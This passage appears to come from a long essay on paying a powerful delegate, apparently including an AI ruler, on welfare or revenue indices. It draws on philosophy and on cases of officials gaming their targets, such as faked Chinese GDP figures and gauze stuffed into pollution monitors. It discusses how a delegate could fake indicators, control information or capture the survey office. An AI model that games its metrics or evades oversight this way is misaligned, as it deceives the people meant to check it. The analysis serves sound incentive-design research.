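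Under equal weights, a goal's influence depends on how many indicators the designers assign to it, so the weighting is less neutral than it looks. Two of Singapore's four indicators measure income growth, which therefore determines half of the bonus. If the committee had split unemployment into separate rates for the young and everyone else, and kept the weights equal, unemployment's share of the bonus would have risen from a quarter to two fifths without anybody having decided that jobs mattered more.

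The widths of the bands matter as much as the official weights of 25 percent each. Above the old targets, a minister moved up one step, worth 0.375 months' salary, when unemployment fell by half a percentage point, median income grew by one more point, or GDP grew by two more points. In effect, the committee valued a half-point fall in unemployment the same as two points of GDP growth. That may be sensible, but the official weights don't show it.

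Designers could instead take the weights from market prices, which would work for things people buy but would neglect everything else, as GDP does. They could also survey people about what matters to them, though answers vary and many people have never had to weigh clean rivers against shorter hospital queues. Or researchers could estimate how much each indicator affects life satisfaction and weight it accordingly. The composite would then be an indirect measure of life satisfaction, with most of that measure's gaps but perhaps less noise.

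### Adding the scores or paying on the worst one

Singapore averages its four scores, so a good result on one makes up for a bad result on another. In the committee's own worked example, median income grows by 1 percent, income at the 20th percentile by 0.4 percent and GDP by 4 percent, with unemployment at 3.8 percent. The scores are 50, 0, 100 and 150 percent. Low earners get almost no increase, but ministers still receive 2.25 months' salary, three quarters of the bonus for meeting every target.

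Paying on the worst score prevents this. A third method multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean. The United Nations Development Programme has used a geometric mean since 2010 to combine health, education and income in its Human Development Index. With this method, a strong score can make up for a weak one, but by less and less as the weak one approaches zero. The table shows the resulting bonuses in months of salary.

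| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's example: 50, 0, 100, 150 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented year, old targets: 200, 100, 150, 50 | 3.75 | 3.32 | 1.5 |
| Invented year, new targets: 100, 50, 100, 100 | 2.625 | 2.52 | 1.5 |

The worst-score rule also makes it less profitable to fake a single figure. A delegate that could fake the unemployment rate would gain up to 1.5 months' salary under averaging, but nothing under the worst-score rule unless unemployment were its lowest score. To be sure of gaining, it would have to be able to fake every indicator that might come last.

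The rule's main weakness is that the whole bonus depends on one figure. In the invented year, that figure is GDP growth under the old targets and median income growth under the new ones, so changing the targets would have given ministers a different problem to work on even though nothing in the country had changed. Chance also matters more, because if each of four indicators independently has a one in ten chance of a misleadingly low reading, at least one will be misleading in about 34 percent of years. And if a recession abroad holds GDP growth below 2 percent whatever ministers do, the bonus is zero and they gain nothing that year by protecting jobs, whereas averaging would still reward them for it.

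Designers could combine the two by averaging the scores and cancelling the bonus if any of them falls to zero. This would have stopped the payment in the committee's example and, in ordinary years, still rewarded improvement in every indicator below its cap. But ministers would lose the entire bonus if low-income growth were 0.4 percent and keep most of it if growth were 0.5 percent, which gives them a reason to spend heavily on the last tenth of a point. The geometric mean avoids most of that jump if the scores rise smoothly instead of in Singapore's steps of 50 percent.

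## The case against paying on any welfare index

Some people would object to paying a delegate to raise life satisfaction even if statisticians could measure it exactly for everybody, including children and prisoners, and nobody could tamper with the result. One objection is that people have reason to run their own lives even when somebody else could make them more satisfied. The other is that citizens should decide what their government aims at, and a payment formula decides it for them.

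### The experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for the first objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a library, and once inside she doesn't know she is in the tank. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he argues that somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality that people did not make up.

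If Nozick is right, a life can go badly even though it feels wonderful. A measure of life satisfaction would miss this too. The woman in the tank would rate her life at 10 because she believes she wrote the novel.

Nozick also describes a "result machine", which brings about in the real world whatever its user would have achieved herself. This is closer to a capable delegate, since the results are real. Nozick still found it disturbing, because such machines would live people's lives for them. A delegate that found every resident a suitable job, home and spouse might get top marks from all of them and leave them very little to decide.

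Experiments have since weakened the argument. People tend to prefer whatever they already have, which economists call status quo bias, and Nozick asks them to give up their actual lives. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they had always been in the machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 percent wanted to stay. That rose to 87 percent when he said they were in reality prisoners, and was 50 percent when he said they were rich artists in Monaco. The philosopher Dan Weijers later asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine, and their answers split fairly evenly.

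So part of the refusal that Nozick expected comes from attachment to a familiar life. But about half of De Brigard's students chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Their choice is hard to explain if people care only about how their lives feel, although some may have doubted that the machine would keep working.

### When people choose the less happy option

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the study of sleep and pay mentioned earlier, looked at more ordinary decisions than the one about the tank. They put 13 scenarios to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time.

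When people's choices differed from what they expected to make them happier, the differences were mostly in the same direction. Among the Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23 percent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the higher pay, while only 1 percent thought they would be happier with higher pay but would choose more sleep. The gap was widest when students chose between following their passion and a more practical career. There, 35 percent would take the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion, and 3 percent did the reverse.

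Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about eleven other considerations. A sense of purpose counted most, followed by control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. The eleven explained little additional variation in choices overall, but for the choice of career they raised the share explained from 24 to 37 percent. Expected happiness predicted choices least well in scenarios like the career one, which the researchers had based on decisions that students listed as important in their own lives. A delegate that runs schools and labour markets makes many such decisions for people.

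Some psychologists treat these choices as mistakes, and a delegate could claim that it was only correcting them. When the researchers asked the students, 7 percent said that any such choice of theirs had been a mistake, though 23 percent thought they would regret it. Most of these students seem to have known what they were giving up, although people may be slow to admit mistakes. In a pilot question, Benjamin and colleagues asked about a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Significantly more people chose the freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than the other way round.

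Those choices were hypothetical, but Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) studied choices with real consequences in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked their preferred hospital training posts for the national scheme that assigns them. The students also predicted their wellbeing in each post and rated features such as its prestige. Their actual rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between these features than their predicted wellbeing did. Life satisfaction came closer to the actual choices than momentary happiness did, which is a reason to prefer it if a delegate must be paid on a survey.

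### What people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value. Sen distinguishes capabilities from functionings, which are what a person actually does or is, such as being well fed. A fasting monk may be as poorly fed as a starving refugee, but only the monk could choose to eat.

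A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings open to them. Suppose a woman could become a nurse, a teacher or a farmer, and would choose to be a nurse. A delegate that predicts this correctly could close the other two careers to her. She would still become a nurse, and might be just as satisfied, but she would have one career open to her instead of three. Sen would say she had lost something, because choosing is itself part of living well. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that a sensible person's plan of life is the best one for him because it is his own, even if other plans are better in themselves.

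Respecting people's choices is compatible with some restrictions. *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) describes European research in which smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied with their lives where a comprehensive smoking ban was in force, probably because they saw fewer people smoking and so felt less temptation. The ban helped these smokers carry out their own plans, but it did not do this for those who were content to smoke. Adding up both groups' satisfaction does not show whose plans the policy served.

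An index could in principle measure capabilities, but it could not simply count options. Ten brands of soap add less to a life than a second possible career, and somebody has to decide how much less. Sen leaves such judgments to public discussion and declines to fix a list. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, including bodily health, forming one's own idea of a good life, and taking part in politics, and wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a minimum of each. Such a guarantee is easier to use as a limit on what a delegate may do than as a formula for its pay. It also does not rely on satisfaction, which people can report simply because they have learned to expect little.

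### Citizens as reporting stations

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer make the second objection, arguing that anyone who wants to maximise total happiness is picturing the government as a benevolent dictator, with no private interests and no need to win consent. In this picture, citizens are only "metric stations" that report their own satisfaction. They no longer take part in the arguments and bargaining through which people learn about a problem and discover what they want done.

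In his 2019 paper, Stutzer repeats the objection in reply to Frijters and colleagues, who would judge a new regulation by adding up its effects on everybody's happiness. He thinks this mistakes politics for a technical problem of valuation. For example, some people get used to a loss faster than others. Even if a perfect measure of satisfaction identified them, people would still have to decide whether the government should tax them more for that reason.

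*The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) raises the same difficulty about compensation for accidents. Suppose two drivers each lose a leg, and one regains her old satisfaction within a year while the other never does. A court that compensated them for lost satisfaction would give the first driver much less, and many people would think this unfair to her.

Frey and Stutzer also believe that people value having a say in decisions apart from what they gain from the outcome, and call this procedural utility. The best evidence is an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, which Stutzer cites. In 49 Indonesian villages, Olken randomly assigned the choice of development projects either to representatives or to a direct vote of all the villagers. The two methods produced much the same projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice,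 expected to benefit more and were more likely to call the project fair.

Frey and Stutzer found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where people are more satisfied with their lives in cantons that give citizens more rights to propose laws and vote on them. The link is stronger for citizens than for resident foreigners, who live with the results but cannot vote. This is weaker evidence than Olken's, because cantons differ in many other ways, and Stutzer warns that most research on wellbeing shows only correlations.

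All this evidence comes from asking people how satisfied they are, which is awkward for an argument against satisfaction indices. A perfect index would already count whatever people gain from having a say, so a delegate paid on it would have a reason to hold village votes, but only where they raised the score. The objection about authority still stands. Citizens may want to accept lower satisfaction for something else, such as sheltering refugees or keeping a religious duty, and a delegate paid for their satisfaction would have a reason to stop them.

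### Rights, participation and local choice

Frey and Stutzer favour an alternative with two levels. People first agree on basic rules without knowing how those rules will affect them personally. Nobody knows yet whether they will lose a leg, or how quickly they would recover emotionally, so they can agree on a compensation rule that they all think is fair. Everyday politics then takes place within these rules.

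The rules would protect people's freedom to pursue their own idea of a good life. They would also give citizens ways to control politicians, such as referendums. Local questions would be left to local governments, because people feel better informed about decisions made close to home. Research on wellbeing would inform both levels. It could show which voting systems leave people more satisfied, or how much aircraft noise bothers people living under a flight path. Citizens and politicians would then argue about what to do with the findings.

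Stutzer adds that not basing pay or budgets on surveys should help keep the answers honest. If a region received more money when its residents reported being miserable, they would have a reason to exaggerate. He knows of no way to measure wellbeing that gives people an incentive to tell the truth.

### What could reward a delegate instead

A delegate without a stake in an index still needs a reason to govern well. Frey and Stutzer rely mainly on elections to provide one. They assume politicians are as self-interested as anyone else and serve the public to keep their jobs.

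The strength of this incentive depends on how much the delegate's conduct changes its chance of staying. Let V be the value to the delegate of another term, p its chance of winning that term if it governs well, and q its chance if it governs badly. If it would gain g by governing badly, it prefers to govern well when

(p − q)·V > g.

If V is 100, p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, the vote deters any abuse worth less than 50. This deterrence requires voters who can tell good government from bad, a rival worth voting for, an honest count and somebody who can remove a defeated delegate. A delegate that controls the news might raise q to 0.6, and the vote would then deter only abuses worth less than 10. If nobody can remove the delegate, p and q are both 1 and the vote deters nothing.

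A second possibility is to rely on residents' freedom to leave. One family can move without persuading a majority, and local self-government gives it more places to choose from. As in Thompson's model of several AIs, a ruler who takes too much loses producers to neighbouring rulers. But this works only if residents can take their savings to a place that has a different ruler and will admit them. The delegate must also lose something when they leave, and a city with a fixed budget may instead save money when an expensive patient moves away.

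A delegate that can ignore an election can often close a border as well. More than 2.5 million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. A delegate can also keep residents in by controlling information, because people who believe life is worse everywhere else have no reason to leave.

The third possibility is a fixed wage under rules, which is how many countries pay judges. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to cut a sitting federal judge's salary, so Congress cannot use pay to punish an unwelcome ruling. A delegate on a fixed wage gains nothing by pushing up any number. As with Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary, this works only if the delegate already wants to do the job well or people can write down in advance what it has to do.

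The wage can deter abuse only if the delegate might lose it. Suppose an official will earn 100 more over the rest of her career than she could elsewhere, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an auditor would discover a bribe and have her dismissed. Her expected loss from taking a bribe is 30, so a bribe smaller than that isn't worth taking. If she keeps the only records, the chance of discovery falls towards zero. If nobody can dismiss her, her wage is safe whatever she does, and she may be able to raise it herself.

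All three rewards work best when people can watch the delegate and remove it, but people want it to have a stake because they expect to lose the power to do either. This is a serious weakness in the case against an index, but paying on an index has much the same weakness, because a delegate that can overturn an election can also take over the survey office or the fund that pays it.

### Replies from defenders of an index

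Defenders of an index can point out that voters already judge governments by a few crude numbers. Frey and Stutzer themselves report that unemployment and inflation have robust effects on a government's popularity and its chances of re-election, so a politician who wants to stay in office already has a stake in both rates. Life satisfaction covers far more of people's lives, so adding it should improve this stake.

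Frey and Stutzer largely agree with the defenders. They expect a published happiness index to sharpen competition between politicians, and in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008) they say they signed guidelines calling for national indicators of wellbeing. They disagree with the defenders about tying decisions directly to the number. A voter can disregard a good figure if she thinks the government rigged it, or if the government also jailed journalists that year. A payment formula makes such exceptions only if its designers thought of them in advance. But voters also disregard good figures out of party loyalty, which a formula would not do.

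The other reply is that an index can include autonomy. Frey and Stutzer accept that satisfaction surveys already reflect some of it, and designers could add a separate question about how much control people have over their lives. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that their method could supply the weights for an index that predicts what people would choose.

Their own estimates show what could go wrong. The students compared each pair of options on a seven-point scale, from one option being definitely better to the other being definitely better. One point of happiness moved their choices by 0.46 and one point of control by 0.08, so a point of happiness outweighs five points of control, on a scale where the two ends are only six points apart. These weights come from students thinking about jobs, concerts and trips home, and nobody should use them to weigh the loss of a vote or a passport. But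 under any weighted sum, the delegate gains by taking people's choices away if that raises the other scores enough.

Designers could prevent this by cancelling the pay when freedom falls below a minimum. That rule would need an independent judge, as Cowen's rights would. The designers would then have adopted much of what Frey and Stutzer recommend and added a bonus.

A survey question about control also measures only whether people feel in control, and residents whom a delegate steers skilfully may feel this way without having much say. Designers could add legal facts to the index, such as whether residents may vote, quit a job or leave the country. These facts don't depend on how residents feel, but a delegate could keep the legal right to quit while making sure that no other employer was hiring.

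## What officials did when paid for revenue or growth

Stakes have been tied to revenue and growth for longer than to wellbeing, and economists have studied several cases in detail. Most of the officials in these cases had superiors who could dismiss them, so they may have behaved better than a delegate without superiors would. The armed groups of eastern Congo had far less to restrain them and come closest to Olson's bandit.

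### Tax collectors in Punjab

Ancient Rome and the French monarchy sold the right to collect taxes to "tax farmers", who kept some or all of the money. Most governments now pay collectors a salary, which gives them little reason to refuse a bribe. For *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to test performance pay for tax collectors over two years.

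The trial covered the tax on urban property. A team of three officials handles each tax area, or circle, which contains 2,000 to 10,000 properties. The tax on a rented house is ten times the tax on one whose owner lives in it, so an inspector can save a landlord a lot of money by recording a rented house as owner-occupied.

A lottery gave teams in 218 of the province's 482 circles the chance to earn a bonus, which averaged 30 percent of the revenue they collected above the level predicted from past figures. Many of these officials at least doubled their salaries. Some teams earned the bonus on revenue alone. For others, it also depended on a survey of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of their assessments. A third group faced a longer list of criteria, and the tax department could adjust their results.

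By the end of the second year, revenue had grown by about 41 percent in the circles with bonuses and 28 percent in the others. Teams paid on revenue alone collected about 16 percent more current-year tax than teams without a bonus. Teams also judged on the survey collected 8 percent more, and teams judged on the longer list of measures collected 4 percent more, though the 4 percent difference could be due to chance. Taxpayers' satisfaction differed little between the schemes, so the extra measures reduced the revenue gain with very little benefit to residents.

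The bonus also raised the price of a bribe. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees and the inspector offers to record a bill of 4,000. They have 6,000 to share, and if they split it evenly, the bribe is 3,000. With a 30 percent bonus, the deal loses the inspector 1,800 in bonus pay. He wants that back plus half of the remaining 4,200, so the bribe rises to 3,900. The treasury still gets only 4,000.

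Suppose the deal also carries risks that the two of them would together pay 5,000 to avoid. The deal left them 1,000 better off before the bonus but leaves them 800 worse off with it, so the owner now pays the full tax.

Khan and colleagues found signs of both outcomes. Most owners paid no more tax, but they estimated the usual bribe for a property like theirs at about 32 percent more than owners in other circles did. The extra revenue came from a small number of valuable properties that collectors added to the tax rolls or reassessed. More than half of the newly listed properties existed before the trial, so the collectors had probably already known about them.

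The evidence on bribes is less certain than the evidence on revenue, which the researchers could check against bank records. Few people would say whether they had paid a bribe themselves, so the researchers asked what owners of similar properties paid. The trial shows that a share of revenue makes officials collect more, but the collectors had no power over tax rates or public spending, so it cannot show whether a ruler with the same stake would build roads.

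### Armed groups in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) studies what armed groups did when they had more to tax. In 2000, demand for Sony's PlayStation 2 helped push the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price collapsed at the end of the year. Much of the world's new supply came from eastern Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. A team of ten surveyors reconstructed the history since 1995 of 239 villages and 411 mining sites there.

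Coltan is bulky. Porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so armed men on the path can see it and take a share. When the price rose, armed groups fought over coltan mines, then took them over, set up customs posts and protected the miners. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas.

Gold is easy to hide because a miner may find only a few grams in a day. When its price rose sharply after 2006, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their income. They sold work permits, taxed households and markets, and set up courts. In each case, the groups protected the place where they could collect revenue.

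Sánchez de la Sierra measured whether residents benefited with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. The index was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when a militia controlled the village, and about a third of a standard deviation higher under units of the Congolese army, which also collected illegal taxes. It was no higher under armed groups from outside, many of them tied to foreign interests, although they also had a stake in revenue.

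He attributes the difference to how much each group cared about the population. His results only partly support this. Most of the militias' benefit came from regional militias, which residents regarded as legitimate only 20 percent of the time. Village self-defence groups had much closer ties to residents but may have been too weak to protect them. The data also rely on people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier.

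A rise in prices is a poor test of how a ruler's time horizon affects him, because it gives him more to tax but also attracts rivals who may drive him out. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) uses a better test. The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, controlled most of a remote district called Basile. It taxed the average household about $65 a year and ran courts, and its villages suffered half as many attacks as others in the region.

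In 2009 an operation by the Congolese army and the United Nations drove the FDLR out of these villages. The fighters moved to camps in the nearby forest, and the army was spread too thinly to keep them away. The yearly chance of an FDLR attack on a village it had controlled rose from 7 to 24 percent, and the attacks continued for four or five years.

The fighters came mainly to steal. They didn't try to retake the villages and avoided those where soldiers were staying, so revenge or military strategy explains little of the rise. Some victims had lived beside their attackers for years and knew them by name. One villager said that armed men without lasting control pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

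The survey covered only 18 villages in Basile, and they were more remote than most. But the rise remains after comparisons with other villages and corrections for remoteness. It is the most direct evidence available for Olson's claim about horizons, and it also suggests that people who cancel a powerful delegate's stake without disarming the delegate may end up worse off.

### Rubber in the Congo Free State

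King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 the state gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two river basins. Leopold was the majority shareholder in both. The companies tied their European agents' pay to rubber production and gave them armed guards.

According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, the agents met their targets by making each man deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took ten days out of every fourteen. If he fell short, guards might flog him, hold his family hostage or kill him. Men could not tend their fields, and hunger and disease followed. By 1905 collectors had nearly exhausted the rubber vines, and a year later the companies left.

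To estimate the lasting harm, Lowes and Montero compared people who live just inside the old company borders with people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, and the land on both sides was similar. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. Village chiefs inside were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they provided fewer public goods. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas, and some of today's chiefs may come from families the companies had favoured.

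The comparison probably understates the harm, because people outside the borders also lived under Leopold's rule. It also measures the whole system of forced labour, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from the agents' pay.

A long contract does little to prevent overharvesting and abuse if the company's agents are paid on each year's output. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, long enough in principle to give both companies a reason to spare the vines and the people. But an agent paid on this year's rubber gained nothing from a vine that would still be alive in twenty years.

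Residents' freedom to leave also differed. In eastern Congo, more people moved into militia-controlled villages, so a militia that protected people could gain taxpayers. Guards in the Free State lived in the villages and could seize a man's relatives, so it was dangerous for him to run. Property owners in Punjab could not move their buildings, but a legal formula limited their tax bills and they could appeal.

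Rubber and coltan both depend on human labour, so needing workers did not by itself make the companies treat them well. Collecting rubber took no training and little equipment, and an agent could replace a worker who died as long as there were other men to force into the forest. A revenue stake protects people's health only if illness and death among them would reduce the revenue the delegate expects to collect while still in charge.

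### Promotion for growth in China

China's Communist Party appoints the leaders of every province and can promote, move or retire them. From the 1980s many economists saw this as a tournament in which the leaders with the fastest provincial growth won the best jobs. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou tested the idea in 2005 with records of 254 provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. A one-standard-deviation increase in average growth raised the chance of promotion by about a third. Average growth over a leader's whole term mattered more than growth in any one year.

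Later studies cast doubt on the tournament. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that growth helped officials rise within the party's Central Committee. Education, ties to senior leaders and the revenue a province collected all helped. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that growth improved a provincial leader's chances mainly when he had connections at the top. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found a stronger link between growth and promotion in counties than in provinces.

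The party could also have produced Li and Zhou's result by sending its favourites to provinces that were about to do well, or by giving them more money to invest. Growth would then go with promotion without causing it. The lower ranks probably give better evidence of what a growth stake does, since superiors there have many similar counties to compare. Officials who believe that growth brings promotion will pursue growth even if they are wrong.

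Some of what officials did for growth harmed residents. Jia found that industrial pollution rose when provincial governors gained connections to the top leadership, which improved their chances of promotion. This fits the theory that rewarding one task draws effort away from others, although well-connected governors may also have found it easier to ignore environmental rules.

Chinese local governments also ran up debts, which auditors put at 10.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2010 and 17.9 trillion by June 2013, including guarantees. A leader could borrow for a new road or industrial park, report the construction as growth and move to another post before the loans came due. But the pursuit of promotion doesn't explain all of this borrowing, because the central government had ordered a huge stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis and left local governments to raise much of the money.

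### Growth that never happened

Local officials also invented growth. For years the outputs reported by the provinces added up to more than the National Bureau of Statistics' figure for the whole country. The bureau knew that local figures were too high and corrected for it. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song, 2019) found that these corrections had averaged about 5 percent of GDP since the mid-2000s. The excess came from industrial output and investment, which officials had good reason to exaggerate.

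The four economists then recalculated output from value-added tax receipts. The national tax authority collects this tax, so a local official who reports a fictitious factory would have to find someone to pay tax on its sales. The bureau's corrections looked about right until 2008 but too small afterwards. The economists estimated that national growth from 2008 to 2016 was about 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. Over eight years, that would make the 2016 economy roughly 12 percent smaller than reported.

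Other economists dispute the national estimate. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used satellite images of lights at night to decide how much weight to give other indicators, and concluded that official figures might even understate China's growth. There is less doubt that provinces inflated their figures, because some provincial governments admitted it. In 2018, Inner Mongolia's government said that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

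Liaoning, in the northeast, admitted a year earlier that its cities and counties had invented tax revenue between 2011 and 2014. Superiors judged Liaoning's officials by the reported total instead of paying them a share of what they collected, so a false entry in the accounts helped them as much as a real payment would have. A revenue stake resists fraud only if the delegate's reward comes out of the money it actually collects, because somebody has to hand over that money.

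National governments have similar reasons to exaggerate. Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with night lights in 184 countries in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, published in 2022. More production usually means more light, and satellites record the light without asking the government. He estimated the relationship

growth in reported GDP = (β + γA) × growth in lights,

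where A measures how authoritarian a country is. If governments were equally honest and their economies used light in the same way, γ would be zero. He found that it was positive, so the same growth in lights went with more reported growth in autocracies. The estimates suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. A true rate of 2 percent would then become 2.7 percent in the official figures.

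The gap remained after Martínez checked many other ways autocracies might differ, such as having more industry that produces output without much light. It was also larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating. Poor countries qualify for cheap World Bank loans, which gives them a reason not to look richer than they are, and the gap appeared only after countries had grown too rich for these loans. This is good evidence of manipulation in general, but lights are too noisy a measure to prove that any particular government lied.

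### New targets after 2013

In December 2013 the party's Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers, told local authorities to stop ranking leaders by GDP alone. It gave more weight to pollution, wasted resources and debt, and dropped the GDP test in some poor counties with fragile environments. A few months earlier, the government had told the region around Beijing to reduce fine particles in the air by about 25 percent between 2012 and 2017. The capital itself had to get down to roughly 60 micrograms per cubic metre, and it reported 58.

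Such reports may have been unreliable. Cities had long earned credit for "blue-sky days", when a pollution index stayed at or below 100. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang studied readings from 2001 to 2010 and found suspiciously few just above 100. They judged the data from about half the cities they studied to be dubious.

The government responded by installing automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared each city's figures before and after the switch. Reported levels of larger particles immediately jumped by 35 percent, while satellite data showed no matching change in the air. Local officials had apparently been hiding about a quarter of the pollution.

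China's air became much cleaner after the monitors arrived. Fine-particle pollution fell by around 40 percent between 2013 and 2020, and satellite data also show the decline. The new targets do not explain all of the improvement, since the central government also closed factories and paid households to stop burning coal. Still, this is the clearest recorded case of officials improving something valuable after it began to count towards their careers.

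Some officials tampered with the air-quality monitors instead. In Xi'an, staff stuffed gauze into the monitors' air intakes. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, a court convicted 16 people of interfering with six monitoring stations about a hundred times. The head of the city's environmental bureau had ordered the interference.

Others met the target but left some residents without heating. In the winter of 2017, as the deadline approached, officials in parts of northern China removed coal stoves before gas or electric heating was ready. Some schoolchildren in Hebei had lessons outside because it was warmer in the sun than in their classrooms. In December the environment ministry told cities to let people burn coal where they had no other heating.

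### What an independent statistics office can stop

Liaoning's invented taxes, Inner Mongolia's missing factories and the gauze in Xi'an were all ways of falsifying a figure. A statistics office can stop much of this if it collects its own data and the officials it measures cannot dismiss its staff. In 2019 China's national statistics bureau took over calculating provincial GDP, and the revised figure for Tianjin's 2018 output was 29 percent below the one the city had published.

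But the bureau answers to the national government, which has its own growth targets. The bureau can correct a province more freely than it can contradict Beijing. A delegate that rules a whole country would need to be checked by people, or by instruments such as satellites, outside its control.

An honest audit would not have caught the other failures, because officials really did deliver the rubber in the Free State, the extra taxes in Punjab and the roads that Chinese cities built on credit. But they pursued the reward in ways that hurt people or left something more useful undone.

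Even when instruments are accurate, officials can focus their effort on what the instruments measure. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang studied water monitors on Chinese rivers, which detect pollution only from upstream. After water quality began to affect promotions, officials imposed much stricter rules on factories just upstream of a monitor than on those just downstream. The readings were correct, but people who lived downstream of the monitor gained much less. Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao found that where rivers crossed provincial borders, the pollution that counted towards promotion fell, while heavy metals, which did not count, stayed as high as before.

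A statistics office can help people notice such effects by publishing figures that do not affect anyone's pay. The survey in Punjab revealed the higher bribes, which the revenue accounts could not show. Somebody else must then be able to overrule the delegate or change its terms.

Better checking can also lead officials to build wasteful projects instead of inventing figures. Suppose an official needs another point of growth. He can borrow to build a bridge that nobody needs, or he can invent the figure. The bridge takes 5 units of effort and trouble, and inventing the figure takes 2, plus the expected penalty. With a 10 percent chance of discovery and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 2, so lying totals 4 and he lies. If an independent office raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, lying totals 12, so he builds the bridge. The growth figure is then accurate, but residents have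 to repay the loan.

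## Whether the stake protects people whose work is not needed

The rubber agents of the Congo Free State could replace a man who died, but they still needed somebody to collect rubber. Many people in any population do no work that a delegate can tax, and machines may eventually put everyone else in the same position. A delegate with a stake in revenue or output gains from each person in proportion to what that person adds, so it does not gain from people who add nothing.

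Olson's bandit taxes at 50 percent and keeps whatever he doesn't spend. Suppose it costs him 20 a year to keep a resident fed, housed and in good health. If she adds 30 to output, he collects 15 and loses 5. She has to add more than 40 before she is worth keeping to him. Capping the tax rate at 25 percent would help residents as a whole but make her position worse, because she would then have to add more than 80.

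A stake in output reduces how much a resident must produce for the delegate to gain from supporting her, but she must still produce something. In the earlier example, the delegate with that stake taxed at one third and spent all the revenue on public goods. An extra unit of revenue eventually adds 3 to output, because some of the first gain comes back as tax and pays for more public goods. Spending 20 on the resident's upkeep therefore reduces output by 60. If she adds 30 to output herself, she also pays 10 in tax, which adds another 30 and exactly offsets the loss.

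These calculations apply only to people whose upkeep the delegate pays for. The delegate loses nothing by leaving alone a woman who lives on her savings, unless she occupies land or a hospital bed that somebody more productive could use.

### Disabled people, pensioners and children

Officials in Nazi Germany made this kind of calculation about disabled people. From 1939 they sent hospitals and asylums forms to fill in about each patient, including what work the patient did. Doctors used the forms to choose victims, and a patient's ability to work affected their choice. By August 1941 the programme had gassed about 70,000 people. American investigators later found a report at Hartheim, one of the killing centres, with a calculation of how much money and food those deaths would save over ten years. The regime also had eugenic motives, so the case can't show what a budget stake would do alone.

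Pensioners have already paid their taxes, and a delegate with a stake in future revenue gains nothing from rewarding them for it. It may still pay their pensions to keep younger people working and paying tax. A worker of 40 who sees the delegate abandon the old learns that her own pension is worthless, and she may hide her savings or put less effort into taxed work. Workers also have disabled relatives and know they could fall ill themselves. This gives the delegate a reason to fund some care, but only while it needs the workers' effort, and the reason is weakest for a disabled person who has no family.

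For the delegate, a child is an investment. Suppose a child costs the delegate 10 a year for 18 years and then pays 20 a year in tax for 45 years. If the delegate discounts the future at 6 percent a year, the costs and the taxes are each worth about 108 today, so it breaks even. At 5 percent it would pay for the child, and at 8 percent it would not. The decision depends as much on the child's prospects of finding work as on the discount rate. A delegate that expected machines to do most work within 20 years would have reason to close schools now, long before any worker lost a job.

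### What comparative advantage guarantees

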